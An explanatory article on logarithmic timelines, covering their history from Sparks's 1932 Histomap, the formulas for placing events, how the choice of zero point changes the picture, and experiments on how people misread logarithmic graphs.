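# Logarithmic timelines and the case for accelerating history

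## What is a logarithmic timeline, and why use one?

On an ordinary, linear timeline, equal distances stand for equal numbers of years. On a logarithmic timeline, they stand for equal ratios of time, measured from a chosen zero point, usually the present. The period from 10 to 100 years ago takes up as much space as the period from 1 billion to 10 billion years ago, because each covers a tenfold change. Teachers and designers use logarithmic timelines to fit the history of the universe on a single sheet. The major events of cosmic, biological and human history seem to come faster and faster on these charts, and some writers take this as evidence that a technological singularity is near. A technological singularity is a period of technological change, usually driven by artificial intelligence, so fast that life after it is hard to foresee.

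### The trouble with a linear scale

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old. If a line one metre long stands for all of that, each millimetre covers 13.8 million years. The dinosaurs (birds aside) die out less than 5 millimetres from the end. Everything since the invention of farming, about 11,000 years ago, takes up less than a thousandth of a millimetre, which is too small to draw with a pen. Making the line longer doesn't help much, because it would have to run for about 12.5 kilometres to give the age of farming a single centimetre. A biology lecture from the University of Western Ontario uses a scale of one millimetre per year for the history of the Earth alone, which makes the line 4,600 kilometres long, roughly the distance from Cape Breton to Vancouver.

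The best-known answer, the Cosmic Calendar, keeps the linear scale but replaces distance with a familiar length of time. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised it in his 1977 book *The Dragons of Eden* and his 1980 television series *Cosmos*. It compresses the history of the universe into one year, from the Big Bang at the start of 1 January to the present at midnight on 31 December. A day on the calendar represents about 38 million years, an hour 1.6 million years and a second 438 years. The Solar System forms in early September. Dinosaurs appear around Christmas Day and are gone on the 30th. Modern humans, if they are 200,000 years old, appear less than eight minutes before midnight. Farming begins about 25 seconds before midnight, and Gutenberg prints with movable type 1.3 seconds before. In Globaia's *The Cosmic Year*, an interactive version, all of recorded history fits into roughly the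 last 11 seconds.

The calendar teaches proportion well, though it is easy to get the sums wrong. Wait But Why's *Putting Time In Perspective* uses a 24-hour day for the history of the Earth and gives modern humans the last second. One second of that day is about 52,500 years, so a species 200,000 years old should get nearly four. The calendar is much less useful as a chart. To see where the Bronze Age falls relative to the Black Death, a reader has to magnify the calendar's last ten seconds, and then magnify again to see events within a single lifetime. *Putting Time In Perspective* solves this with a series of growing timelines, each containing all the earlier ones. A logarithmic timeline does the same on one line, with the magnification changing smoothly along it.

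### Logarithms and equal ratios

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number. The logarithm of 100 is 2, because 10 × 10 = 100, and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Numbers in between have logarithms in between: for 200 it is about 2.3. What makes logarithms useful is that they turn multiplication into addition:

log(a × b) = log a + log b

Multiplying any number by 10 adds 1 to its logarithm, and multiplying it by 2 adds about 0.3. On a linear ruler, the distance from 200 to 400 is a hundred times the distance from 2 to 4, but on a logarithmic ruler the two distances are the same because both are doublings.

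Doncaster's *Archaeological ages* uses a logarithmic timeline for the human past. On it, 1 million years ago lies midway between 2 million and 500,000 years ago, because each equal step towards the present halves the number of years before the present. On a linear scale, the midpoint would be 1.25 million years ago. A single chart can then show both the first part of the Old Stone Age, which lasted 3 million years, and the Iron Age, which lasted about 700 years.

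The same one-metre line can also be drawn on a logarithmic scale, counting back from the present. Zero has no logarithm, so the line has to stop short of the present, in this case at one year ago. From 1 year to 13.8 billion years is a little over ten factors of ten, so each factor of ten gets just under 10 centimetres.

| Event | Years ago | Cosmic Calendar | Distance from the recent end, linear metre | Distance from the recent end, logarithmic metre |
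|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bang | 13.8 billion | 1 January | 100 cm | 100 cm |
| Solar System forms | 4.57 billion | early September | 33 cm | 95 cm |
| Dinosaurs die out | 66 million | 30 December | 0.5 cm | 77 cm |
| Modern humans | 200,000 | 8 minutes to midnight | 0.014 mm | 52 cm |
| Farming | 11,000 | 25 seconds to midnight | 0.0008 mm | 40 cm |
| Gutenberg's press | 575 | 1.3 seconds to midnight | 0.00004 mm | 27 cm |

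The period since farming began, invisible on a linear timeline, now takes up 40 per cent of the line. Early periods shrink to make room, and the first nine billion years of the universe get less than 5 centimetres. This is especially inconvenient for geologists, who would do better with another scale to show the Silurian period, for example. The last 20 million years take up 72 centimetres of the metre, while the nearly half a billion years from the first abundant animal fossils to the end of the dinosaurs take up about 9.

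In *Timelines Revisited*, Brehmer, Lee and colleagues (2016) recommend a logarithmic scale for timelines "with long extents and a skewed distribution of events", and for stories that emphasize recent events. Logarithmic timelines are rare. Of the 263 timelines and timeline tools they surveyed, 148 used ordinary dates on an even scale, 104 showed only the order of events and ignored the distances between them, and 6 used a logarithmic scale. They advise designers to open a story with a familiar linear timeline and then animate the change to a logarithmic one.

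### Semi-log and log-log charts

A timeline has a single axis. Arguments about accelerating history require a second axis for a quantity that changes over time, and either or both axes can be logarithmic.

A semi-log chart has one linear axis, used here for time, and one logarithmic axis. Suppose a town of 1,000 people doubles every ten years, to 2,000, then 4,000, then 8,000. On an ordinary chart the curve bends upwards, since each rise is twice the last. On a semi-log chart every doubling covers the same vertical distance, so the points lie on a straight line, and the steepness of the line shows the rate of growth. Growth at a constant percentage rate, in this case about 7 per cent a year, is called exponential. It eventually produces enormous numbers, but it does not reach infinity at any date.

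Hyperbolic growth does have such a date. Its formula is

C / (t* − t)

where t is the present date, t* is a fixed later date and C is a constant. Let C be 100 and t* the year 100. The quantity is then 1 when t is 0, 2 when t is 50, 4 when t is 75 and 8 when t is 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100, where the formula gives infinity. That date is the mathematical singularity. It is a property of the fitted curve, and nothing in the algebra connects it with the technological singularity, although the shared word makes the two easy to run together. On a semi-log chart hyperbolic growth still bends upwards, ever more steeply, until it is vertical at t*.

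Straightening the curve requires a log-log chart, in which both axes are logarithmic. The horizontal axis shows the time left until t*. With 100 years left the quantity in the example is 1, with 10 years left it is 10, and with one year left it is 100. Every tenfold fall in the remaining time brings a tenfold rise in the quantity, so the points form a straight line. The same is true of any power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Counting the time to the wrong date would turn the line into a curve.

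The doubling town's curve instead flattens on this chart as the chosen date approaches, whatever that date is. The town's population grows 512-fold between 100 and 10 years before the date, but less than doubles between 10 years and one year before it. We can therefore use the chart to tell the two kinds of growth apart, at least when the data are good and cover several factors of ten.

Logistic growth is harder to recognise early because it looks exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling, which gives it an S shape on an ordinary chart. Take a population of 10 that starts by doubling about every ten years, in a place that can support 1,000. After 30 years it has reached 75, where unlimited exponential growth would have made it 80. After 100 years it has reached 912, compared with 10,240 under exponential growth. On a semi-log chart the logistic curve starts as a nearly straight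 line, then bends and flattens. Someone with only the first 30 years of data would struggle to tell whether there was a ceiling, let alone how high it was, and any chart that ends in the present may have the same problem.

### From Priestley's chart to Sparks's

Logarithmic timelines give up the even scale, which is fairly recent. According to *History on the Line* (Boyd Davis, 2012), chronologies before the mid-eighteenth century were mostly tables that packed entries close together, so the space a period got depended on how much there was to write about it. In 1753 the Frenchman Jacques Barbeu-Dubourg published a chart on a continuous even scale, and asked why intervals of time should not be counted in degrees, as map-makers count distance. *The Trouble with Timelines* (Rosenberg, 2004) describes Joseph Priestley's *Chart of Biography* of 1765, which drew the lives of famous men as lines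 against a scale of 2,950 years. Priestley thought the chart's "thin and void places" as instructive as the crowded ones. An even scale makes such gaps visible, and it leaves enough room for the crowded places over 2,950 years but not over billions.

People had drawn timelines with uneven scales before. Brehmer and colleagues cite a 1569 chronology by the cartographer Gerardus Mercator, which expanded the periods with many recorded events and contracted the empty ones. A logarithmic timeline instead uses a fixed rule to set how much room each period gets, and the maker then has to find events to put there.

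The first known timeline to follow the logarithmic rule seems to be the "Histomap of Evolution" by John B. Sparks. Wikipedia's *Logarithmic timeline* traces the idea "at least to 1932", the year Sparks copyrighted the chart. The David Rumsey collection's copy of Sparks's *The Histomap of Evolution* (1942), a later edition, also has "Copyright, 1932" in its full title. According to the map dealer's description in Geographicus' *1949 John Sparks Infographic Chart or Histomap of Evolution*, a New Jersey newspaper interviewed Sparks on 13 October 1932, shortly after the chart came out. Geographicus lists editions of 1932, 1942 and 1949 but found no surviving copy of the first in any institution. Its list omits a 1947 printing, Sparks's *The histomap of evolution* (1947), which the Osher Map Library holds with a booklet containing a foreword and bibliography.

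Sparks, an English-born chemical engineer and bacteriologist who worked in the United States, spent fourteen years on the chart. It is 144 centimetres tall, sold for a dollar, and covers "ten thousand million years", more than twice the age that geologists now give the Earth. Sparks's companion chart, *The Histomap* (1931), had shown four thousand years of world history on a sheet 158 centimetres tall. At that scale, the evolution chart would have needed a sheet almost 4,000 kilometres long.

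Sparks gave two reasons for the logarithmic scale, in a passage that Wikipedia quotes. Life becomes more complex over geological time and there are more changes to record, and the most recent periods "hold the most interest for us". An outline therefore needs more and more space towards modern times, and the logarithmic scale provides it without a break. Only the first reason is a claim about the history of life. The second is about readers' interests, and would hold even if nothing had sped up. Most of the later dispute over accelerating history is about how much of the pattern reflects real acceleration and how much reflects our greater interest in recent times.

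The chart's coloured streams begin with single-celled organisms and end, as Geographicus describes them, with Germans, French, British, Russians, Americans, Chinese and others. This confusion of nationality with race was common at the time. The logarithmic scale left a large area of paper for the last few centuries, and Sparks chose to fill it with what seemed important in 1932. The chart also extends into the future, as far as 1990, which an unbroken logarithmic scale can do only if its zero point is later than 1990.

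Others had similar ideas at about the same time. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster tried out a logarithmic timeline, and the British novelist Olaf Stapledon came close to one. Stapledon's first novel, a history of the human future published in 1930, contains five diagrams of time scales. Slocombe (2021), in *Thinking the Future through ‘Stapledon Timelines’*, explains how to construct diagrams of the kind Stapledon used to plan his fiction. The first line runs from ten years ago to ten years ahead. The line beside it covers a hundred years each way, the next covers a thousand, and so on, with slanting strokes to show where each line fits into the next. These diagrams are related to logarithmic timelines but are not an earlier example of them, because each line is linear and only the step from one line to the next is a factor of ten.

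Sparks used the scale again in *The Histomap of Religion* (1952, first copyrighted in 1943), which has "Time in Years to a continuous Logarithmic Scale" down both sides. Not all later wall charts use a continuous scale. Christopher Lloyd's *What on Earth? Wallbook* (2010), which is more than two metres long, approximates a logarithmic scale in steps. Its scale changes twelve times, by a factor of about five on average, going from a billion years per centimetre to five years per centimetre.

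In the 1970s, Gary Oberbrunner and a friend made a logarithmic timeline at their junior high school in Syracuse, New York. They used calculators to work out the logarithms of the dates of extinctions and geological eras, then plotted them on 40 feet of adding-machine tape. The tape ran from the Big Bang to the previous day's lunch, according to Oberbrunner's blog post *Deep Timeline* (Morning Coffee, 2025). That span is nearly thirteen factors of ten, with almost a metre of tape for each. Half a century later, Oberbrunner (2025) built an interactive version that lets the user zoom in on any period and adds new events from the news at its right-hand edge. He says that any such collection is "opinionated", and that personal preference decided which events went in and how much each one counts.

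### Two opposite impressions

The Cosmic Calendar can leave readers thinking that humanity is insignificant because it appears only in the last minutes of the year, while Oberbrunner's tape, which covers the same dates, can leave them thinking that recent history is as full as all the rest put together. Both conclusions treat length on the paper as a measure of importance. Slocombe shows how badly this can mislead even on a linear scale. The First World War takes up a quarter of a twenty-year line but a quarter of one per cent of a two-thousand-year line, although the number of dead is the same.

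People often divide the past in a roughly logarithmic way even without a chart, which lends some support to the impression a logarithmic timeline gives. Ross (2020), in *Time in Powers of Ten*, notes that geologists split roughly the last 600 million years into three eras and historians split the last 5,000 years into three ages, in similar proportions. The most recent division takes up about a tenth of the total in both cases, although the geological record is more than 100,000 times as long. The resemblance could mean either that change speeds up towards the present on both scales or that people divide recent time more finely.

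## How is one built, and what does the zero point change?

The maker of a logarithmic timeline chooses a zero point, then the nearest and farthest times to show, and a formula does the rest. Call the nearest time Tmin and the farthest Tmax. An event at time T from the zero point goes at

x = L × log(T / Tmin) / log(Tmax / Tmin)

where L is the length of the line and x is the distance from the end nearest the zero point. An event at Tmin lands at 0 and an event at Tmax lands at L.

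### Placing the events

The metre that counts back from the present runs from one year ago to the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. The logarithm of 13.8 billion is 10.14, so the line covers 10.14 factors of ten. Farming began 11,000 years ago. The logarithm of 11,000 is 4.04, which puts farming 100 × 4.04 / 10.14 = 39.9 centimetres from the recent end. For a linear metre, the maker divides 11,000 by 13.8 billion to get farming's distance from the recent end as a fraction of the metre.

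The table does the same for eleven events, counting from 2026. The Earth's age comes from *Cosmology and the Origin of the Universe* (Kragh, 2017), and the dates for oxygen, *Homo erectus* and writing come from *A Brief History of the Universe* (Baez, 2012). A nanometre (nm) is a millionth of a millimetre.

| Event | Years ago (T) | log T | Logarithmic metre | Linear metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
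| Big Bang | 13.8 billion | 10.14 | 100 cm | 100 cm |
| Earth forms | 4.54 billion | 9.66 | 95.2 cm | 32.9 cm |
| Oxygen builds up in the air | 2.4 billion | 9.38 | 92.5 cm | 17.4 cm |
| Dinosaurs die out | 66 million | 7.82 | 77.1 cm | 4.8 mm |
| First *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million | 6.28 | 61.9 cm | 0.14 mm |
| Modern humans | 200,000 | 5.30 | 52.3 cm | 0.014 mm |
| Farming | 11,000 | 4.04 | 39.9 cm | 800 nm |
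| Writing | 5,500 | 3.74 | 36.9 cm | 400 nm |
| Gutenberg's press | 575 | 2.76 | 27.2 cm | 42 nm |
| Telephone | 150 | 2.18 | 21.5 cm | 11 nm |
| World Wide Web | 35 | 1.54 | 15.2 cm | 2.5 nm |

On the linear metre, the whole history of the Web is about as long as a DNA molecule is wide.

Changing the base of the logarithm doesn't affect the picture, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. Changing the unit of time doesn't either, because the formula uses only ratios of times. A date that is 10 per cent too old moves its event by 4 millimetres, wherever the event falls on the line. Using Baez's date of 250,000 years ago for the first *Homo sapiens*, instead of 200,000, would move them by about a centimetre.

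To read a date off the line, run the formula backwards:

T = Tmin × (Tmax / Tmin)^(x / L)

The midpoint of the logarithmic timeline is the square root of Tmin × Tmax, here about 117,000 years ago, when our species already existed. The midpoint of a metre-long linear timeline is 6.9 billion years ago, more than two billion years before the Sun formed.

### Where to stop before the present

Stopping the line one year before the present is convenient, but nothing in the history of the universe requires it. If the line instead runs up to one day ago, it covers 12.7 factors of ten. The time since farming began then takes up 52 per cent of it instead of 40, and the past year, which the first line left out, takes up 20 per cent. Everything before the end of the dinosaurs shrinks from 23 centimetres to 18, and the half-way point moves from 117,000 years ago to about 6,100, shortly before the invention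 of writing. The twelve-metre tape from the school project that Morning Coffee recalls ended at the previous day's lunch, so nearly two and a half metres of it must have covered the year before the project.

With a cut-off one second ago, the time since farming began would take up 65 per cent of the chart, and a more recent cut-off could bring that share arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. With a cut-off a century ago, the share is 25 per cent and the Web is no longer on the chart. Moving the far end matters much less. Starting with the Earth instead of the Big Bang would shorten the chart by less than half of one tenfold step, and farming's share would rise only from 40 to 42 per cent.

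The chart also changes as the present moves. If someone redrew the metre in 2126, again stopping one year short, farming would shift by less than half a millimetre, because 100 years adds little to 11,000. The Web would move from 15.2 centimetres to 21.0, roughly where the telephone is now. The years from 1926 to 2025 take up nearly 20 centimetres on today's chart but would take up less than 3 on the new one. The following century would fill the space they leave, regardless of what happens in it. Baez's list, which dates from August 2012, puts the invention of the computer "60 years ago". That label is already 14 years out of date, but the one for the dinosaurs will remain accurate enough for a very long time.

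The geologist Walter Alvarez tried other ways to keep the present in view in a Berkeley course on big history, which runs from the Big Bang to today. *From Concept to Reality*, an account by one of the students, describes handouts made of stacked linear timelines, each magnifying the last 10 per cent of the one before. They showed detail that a plain chart of factors of ten left out. With more than about three timelines, though, it became hard to remember that each covered only a tenth of the one before. A stack that starts at the Big Bang needs seven to get down to the last 13,800 years, most of them since farming began. Alvarez also drew hybrids of linear and logarithmic scales. The student later helped create ChronoZoom, a computer timeline that lets the user zoom from all of cosmic history to a single day.

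### Counting forward from the Big Bang

According to Wikipedia, the present is the most common zero point but the Big Bang is the most natural one. With the zero point at the Big Bang, T is the age of the universe when an event took place, and the cut-off is at the early end, usually at the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Describing anything earlier would require a quantum theory of gravity, and physicists have no complete one. The universe is now about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so the line covers 61 factors of ten. The first second takes up 43 of them. Everything since the Earth formed takes up 0.17 of a factor, or less than 3 millimetres of a one-metre line.

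The ages and temperatures in the next table come from Baez, except those for the Planck time, the Earth and the present age. Temperatures are in kelvin (K), degrees above absolute zero.

| Age of the universe | Event | Temperature | Distance from the early end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds | Planck time | unknown | 0 cm |
| 10⁻¹¹ seconds | Electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force become distinct | 1–2 quadrillion K | 53.0 cm |
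| 0.00005 seconds | Quarks bind into protons and neutrons | about 2 trillion K | 64.0 cm |
| 1 second | Neutrinos stop interacting with other particles | 10 billion K | 71.0 cm |
| 3 minutes | Helium nuclei start to form | 1 billion K | 74.7 cm |
| 380,000 years | Atoms form | 3,000 K | 92.5 cm |
| 550 million years | The first stars heat and ionise the gas around them | 30 K | 97.7 cm |
| 9.3 billion years | Earth forms | 4 K | 99.7 cm |
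| 13.8 billion years | Present | 2.7 K | 100 cm |

This line is even worse than a linear one for showing human history. A century barely changes the ratio between two ages of several billion years, so recent years all get about the same length, roughly 1/140 of their length on the linear metre. The start of the Web is less than an atom's width from the end.

The universe also seems to slow down. The gaps between successive events grow from fractions of a second to minutes, then to hundreds of thousands of years, then to billions. *Did time begin?* (Frampton, 2007) converts both the linear and logarithmic scales to a 24-hour day. On the linear day, the first nuclei form a trillionth of a second after midnight and the Sun at about 4 pm. On the logarithmic day, which starts at the Planck time, the nuclei form at 5 pm and galaxies at 11.25 pm. Frampton mistakenly puts the Sun at 11.48 pm and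 Julius Caesar a trillionth of a second before midnight, when the formula gives 11.56 pm and about a ten-thousandth of a second before midnight. Frampton thinks that, for fundamental physics, more happened in the first second than in all the time since. Historians would be unlikely to agree, but the slowing is real if measured by temperature. The universe cooled from 10 billion kelvin to 1 billion in about three minutes, while the most recent tenfold fall, from about 30 kelvin to 2.7, took more than 13 billion years.

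Those two falls also show why cosmologists like this scale. Frampton explains that the temperature of the radiation filling space varies inversely with the distances between galaxies. For roughly the first 50,000 years, those distances grew as the square root of the universe's age, so a hundredfold increase in age brought a tenfold fall in temperature. Later they grew somewhat faster, as the age to the power of two-thirds. Through both periods, the density fell about a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in age. Equal lengths of the line therefore represent roughly equal proportional changes in physical conditions, at least until the last few billion years, when dark energy began to speed up the expansion. On a linear timeline one metre long, everything up to the first atoms would take up only 0.03 millimetres.

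Ratios also matter for how particles behave. A reaction or decay has little effect while the universe is much younger than the time the process takes. A neutron outside an atomic nucleus lasts about 15 minutes on average. When the universe was one second old, hardly any had decayed, and after an hour nearly all the free ones had. An hour makes no such difference when the universe is a billion years old.

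Most of the earliest epochs are named after the forces or particles of the time. The Planck epoch comes first. In many models, a grand unification epoch follows, in which electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces are a single force. Kragh places inflation, a brief and enormous expansion of space, between about 10⁻³⁶ and 10⁻³³ seconds, which would take up 5 centimetres of the metre. During the electroweak epoch, electromagnetism and the weak force are still one. In the quark epoch that follows, it is too hot for protons and neutrons to hold together.

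The Centre for Theoretical Cosmology's *The Origins of the Universe* describes the account of cosmic history from about a hundredth of a second after the Big Bang as the most reliable, and observations have tested it stringently. That period fills only the last third of the line. Particle accelerators can recreate the conditions at about 10⁻¹¹ seconds, but the first 53 centimetres of the line cover earlier times and rest on extrapolation and theory. Starting the line at 10⁻¹¹ seconds instead of the Planck time reduces the first second's share of its length from 71 per cent to 38.

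Even the word "second" is hard to apply to the earliest moments of the universe. *Limits of time in cosmology* (2016) cites a standard textbook on gravitation for the point that no actual clock could time them. The caesium atoms in atomic clocks, for instance, could not exist before the universe was about 380,000 years old.

Some physicists take the missing zero as a reason to call the universe infinitely old, since a logarithmic scale places the Big Bang infinitely far back. *Gravitation and cosmology with York time* (2016) quotes Charles Misner, who in 1969 called the universe "meaningfully infinitely old, since infinitely many things have happened". A textbook by Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz, which *The problem of singularities and chaos in cosmology* (2010) quotes, describes one such infinite series of events. In it, the universe oscillates infinitely many times before any given moment,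 and the oscillations crowd together towards the beginning. They call the logarithm of time the "natural variable" for describing this. Kragh reports that most physicists consider the infinite past "nothing but a formal trick" and hold that there was a Big Bang about 14 billion years ago. All but a finite number of the oscillations would also fall before the Planck time, where the theory that predicts them can't be relied on.

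The forward line can also end at a point other than the present. In *A Dying Universe*, Adams and Laughlin (1996) measure time by the base-10 logarithm of the universe's age in years, and follow its history from about 10, which is now, to 100. The smallest stars burn out at about 13. Protons, if they decay at all, do so between 30 and 40, and the largest black holes last until nearly 100. On a metre-long line from the Planck time to 10¹⁰⁰ years, the present is at 40 centimetres.

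### A zero point in the future

The maker can also choose a future date, t*, and measure every event by the number of years left until then. If t* is 2050, the present is 24 years from zero, the Web 59 and farming 11,024. The present then has a definite place on the chart, so the chart can run up to it without a separate cut-off. However, the choice of date, like the cut-off, affects how much of the line recent history takes up. The years since the Web take up 10 per cent of the line from the Big Bang to 2026 if the zero point is 2030, 4.5 per cent if it is 2050 and 0.2 per cent if it is the year 3000.

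A common hybrid scale, linear near the present and logarithmic further back, uses log(1 + T/T₀), where T is years ago and T₀ is a number of years the maker chooses. This equals log((T + T₀)/T₀), which is what the placement formula gives for a zero point T₀ years in the future. In 2026, someone who picks T₀ = 24 to make a chart readable will therefore draw the same timeline as someone who sets the zero point at 2050 because they believe history is heading toward that year.

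The two approaches give different charts when the timeline is redrawn in later years. The hybrid's zero point always stays 24 years ahead of the present, while a fixed date gets closer, and the years just before it take up more and more of the line. On a timeline that counts down to 2050, the nine years from 2040 to 2049 take up as much space as the 216 years from 1810 to 2026, and there is no place for 2051. A maker who means this as a picture of history is assuming that the date marks a real limit and that the years leading up to it deserve the extra space. Some writers find their date by fitting a curve to past events, so the assumption is at least based on data. A future zero point may also be only a way to leave blank space on the paper, as it perhaps was for Sparks, whose chart ran on to 1990.

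### The same dates on different lines

None of these choices changes a date, the order of events or the ratio between two gaps in years. Farming came about 10,400 years before Gutenberg's press, and the press came about 540 years before the Web, so the first gap is about 19 times as long as the second. On the metre-long logarithmic timeline that counts back from the present, the two gaps measure 12.6 and 12.0 centimetres. A reader who goes by the spacing will therefore see a steady pace rather than the great acceleration they would see from the dates.

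The choices do change which period is in the middle and how much of the line each part of history gets.

| Version of the line | Half-way point | Share since the Earth formed | Share since farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.9 billion years ago | 33% | 0.00008% |
| Back from 2026, stopping one year ago | 117,000 years ago | 95% | 40% |
| Back from 2026, stopping one day ago | 6,100 years ago | 96% | 52% |
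| Back from 2050, stopping in 2026 | 575,000 years ago | 94% | 30% |
| Forward from the Big Bang, starting at the Planck time | about 10⁻¹³ seconds after the Big Bang | 0.3% | 0.0000006% |

A logarithmic line that counts back from the present does not by itself make history look crowded towards the end. If something had happened once every million years since the Big Bang, nine-tenths of the events would fall in the oldest 10 centimetres of the metre, and the most recent 59 centimetres would be empty. To fill the recent end evenly, the maker needs events that come closer and closer together in years. On a line that counts forward from the Big Bang, even spacing requires events that come further and further apart.

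On Baez's page, 58 of the 61 entries that count back from the present fall within the last third of cosmic time, the period since the Solar System formed. Of the 11 entries that count from the Big Bang, 7 fall within the first 17 minutes.

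## Do people read logarithmic scales correctly?

In several experiments, about half the people who saw a logarithmic axis misread it, usually by treating equal distances as equal amounts, as they would on a linear axis. But people who see the early part of an exponential curve on a linear axis underestimate how much it will grow. So which scale people read better depended a good deal on what the researchers asked. Most of the experiments used semi-log charts of epidemics, which put time on the linear axis, so their results are only indirect evidence about how people read logarithmic timelines.

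### One epidemic on two scales

In spring 2020, newspapers and governments were publishing COVID-19 curves on both linear and logarithmic scales. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) tested how well people read them in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. They showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's total deaths up to 18 April, half on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one, and asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. In the linear group 84 per cent answered correctly, compared with 41 per cent in the logarithmic group, which is worse than chance. The gap was wider for an invented disease, which nobody could have read about in the news. About 92 per cent answered correctly with the linear scale and about 10 per cent with the logarithmic one.

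The death toll was rising by more people each week but by a smaller percentage, so the curve steepened on the linear chart and flattened on the logarithmic one. Anyone who read the slope of the logarithmic chart as the number of new deaths would have picked the wrong week.

Both groups also predicted the total for 25 April. The total was 39,014 when the survey began and 54,256 on that date. *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020) reports that the linear group predicted 63,429 on average and the logarithmic group predicted 71,250, although the two groups were about equally confident. A reader commented on the post that the logarithmic axis had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000. This may explain much of the error. The point for 54,256 is 73 per cent of the way from the lower label to the upper one, so someone who assumes even spacing between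 the labels will read it as about 76,000. Some people in the logarithmic group may have extended the curve quite well and then misread the axis.

The evidence that the scale changed people's opinions is weaker. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the scale made no significant difference to support for closing businesses, the preferred date for reopening them, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for masks. The linear group was slightly more worried about the health crisis, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The policy effects appear only after adjusting for other variables, including performance on the comprehension questions, which the scale itself had affected. The adjustment therefore compares most of the linear group with an unusual minority of the logarithmic group, and the two may differ in other ways.

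Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, surveyed 2,500 Canadians between 3 and 5 April. One group saw a linear graph of cases, another a logarithmic graph and a third no graph. All three gave essentially the same answers about whether they supported the order to stay at home and when they expected people to return to work. More than half gave the order the maximum score of 10, which left little room for a graph to raise support. Respondents may also have already made up their minds or seen both kinds of graph in the news.

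The two papers' unadjusted results on policy agree, although their titles contradict each other. The main difference between the studies is that the Canadian survey didn't test whether people could read the graphs.

In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2021) asked 266 online workers to predict case numbers in four real countries and another 403 to predict them in an imaginary one. Prediction errors were larger with logarithmic axes in both studies, but only in an analysis that the researchers adopted after their preregistered tests found nothing significant. Across both scales combined, about three-quarters of the predictions were too low. The preprint, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, also reports that people who saw logarithmic graphs thought the virus less dangerous and were less supportive of measures against it. It's still unclear whether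 the choice of scale changes opinions, but it has a large effect on how people read the graph.

### Scientists misread them too

Scientists also misread logarithmic scales. For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America, 623 of whom completed the questions. Each respondent interpreted graphs with either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones. On the overall measure, 93 per cent read the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the log-log graphs. The gap was widest on two questions. On one, 86 per cent were correct with linear graphs and 9 per cent with log-log graphs; on the other, the figures were 88 and 12 per cent. Ecologists encounter logarithmic axes in their work, since 22 per cent of the papers in the journal *Ecology* in 2015 had at least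 one.

Earlier figures from the same survey, in *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017), show what went wrong. Respondents had to describe how rabbit and chipmunk populations changed with distance from the edge of a habitat. Almost everyone could tell whether a population was rising or falling, on either scale. The other questions were much harder on a logarithmic scale:

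| Question | Correct, linear scale | Correct, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Which population changes more steeply? | 86% | 32% |
| Is the population at the edge positive, zero or negative? | 92% | 43% |
| Is the change speeding up, constant or slowing down? | 91% | 30% |

The last question matters most to the case for accelerating history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's charts of milestones have two logarithmic axes, and anyone looking for acceleration in their straight lines has to make the same judgement that 70 per cent of these ecologists got wrong.

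Duncan Menge reports in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, his account of the project, that respondents' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them, and that the researchers found no differences by age, gender or career stage. A journal rejected an early version of the paper partly because a referee had misread its logarithmic axes, thinking they ran up to 10¹⁰⁰ metres when they stopped at 100 metres.

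In a lecture on graphics, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2025) described people's mental number line as compressed at first, with large numbers crowded together, and more linear after education. But to read a logarithmic chart, people also have to turn a position into a value, and school gives them far more practice at this with rulers, whose marks are evenly spaced, than with logarithmic scales.

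### Linear scales hide growth

People underestimate exponential growth even when there is no graph to misread. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) reports an experiment in which people recalled the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 46 per cent on average.

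People also misjudge exponential growth on linear graphs. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, either by pointing to a position or by giving a number. People extended straight lines accurately, but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were scattered around the curve. The researchers could explain the results if people sometimes mistook the exponential curve for a quadratic one, which also bends upwards but falls further and further behind. The bias was smaller when the graph had a logarithmic axis, when the points had no scatter, and among people who knew more mathematics.

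In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. For the two slowest outbreaks, estimates were more accurate on a logarithmic scale. For the faster ones, estimates failed most clearly on a linear axis that ran up to 10,000, where the early growth looked almost flat. A chart might have such an axis if it also included a country where the epidemic was further along. Changing the range of the logarithmic axis made no difference. However, the volunteers had received a briefing on logarithmic scales, which newspaper readers seldom get.

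These results look hard to reconcile with those of Romano and colleagues. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (*Is my visualization better than yours?*, 2023) suspected that the earlier studies disagreed because they used different tasks. The team gave Lithuanian students of languages and computer science a chart of imaginary outbreaks in three countries. Spain had a large early outbreak, the Czech Republic a large later one and Finland a small one. After exclusions, 95 students remained.

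| Task | Correct, linear axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say which of two daily increases was larger | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say whether Czech cases would grow like Spain's or Finland's | 60% | 96% |

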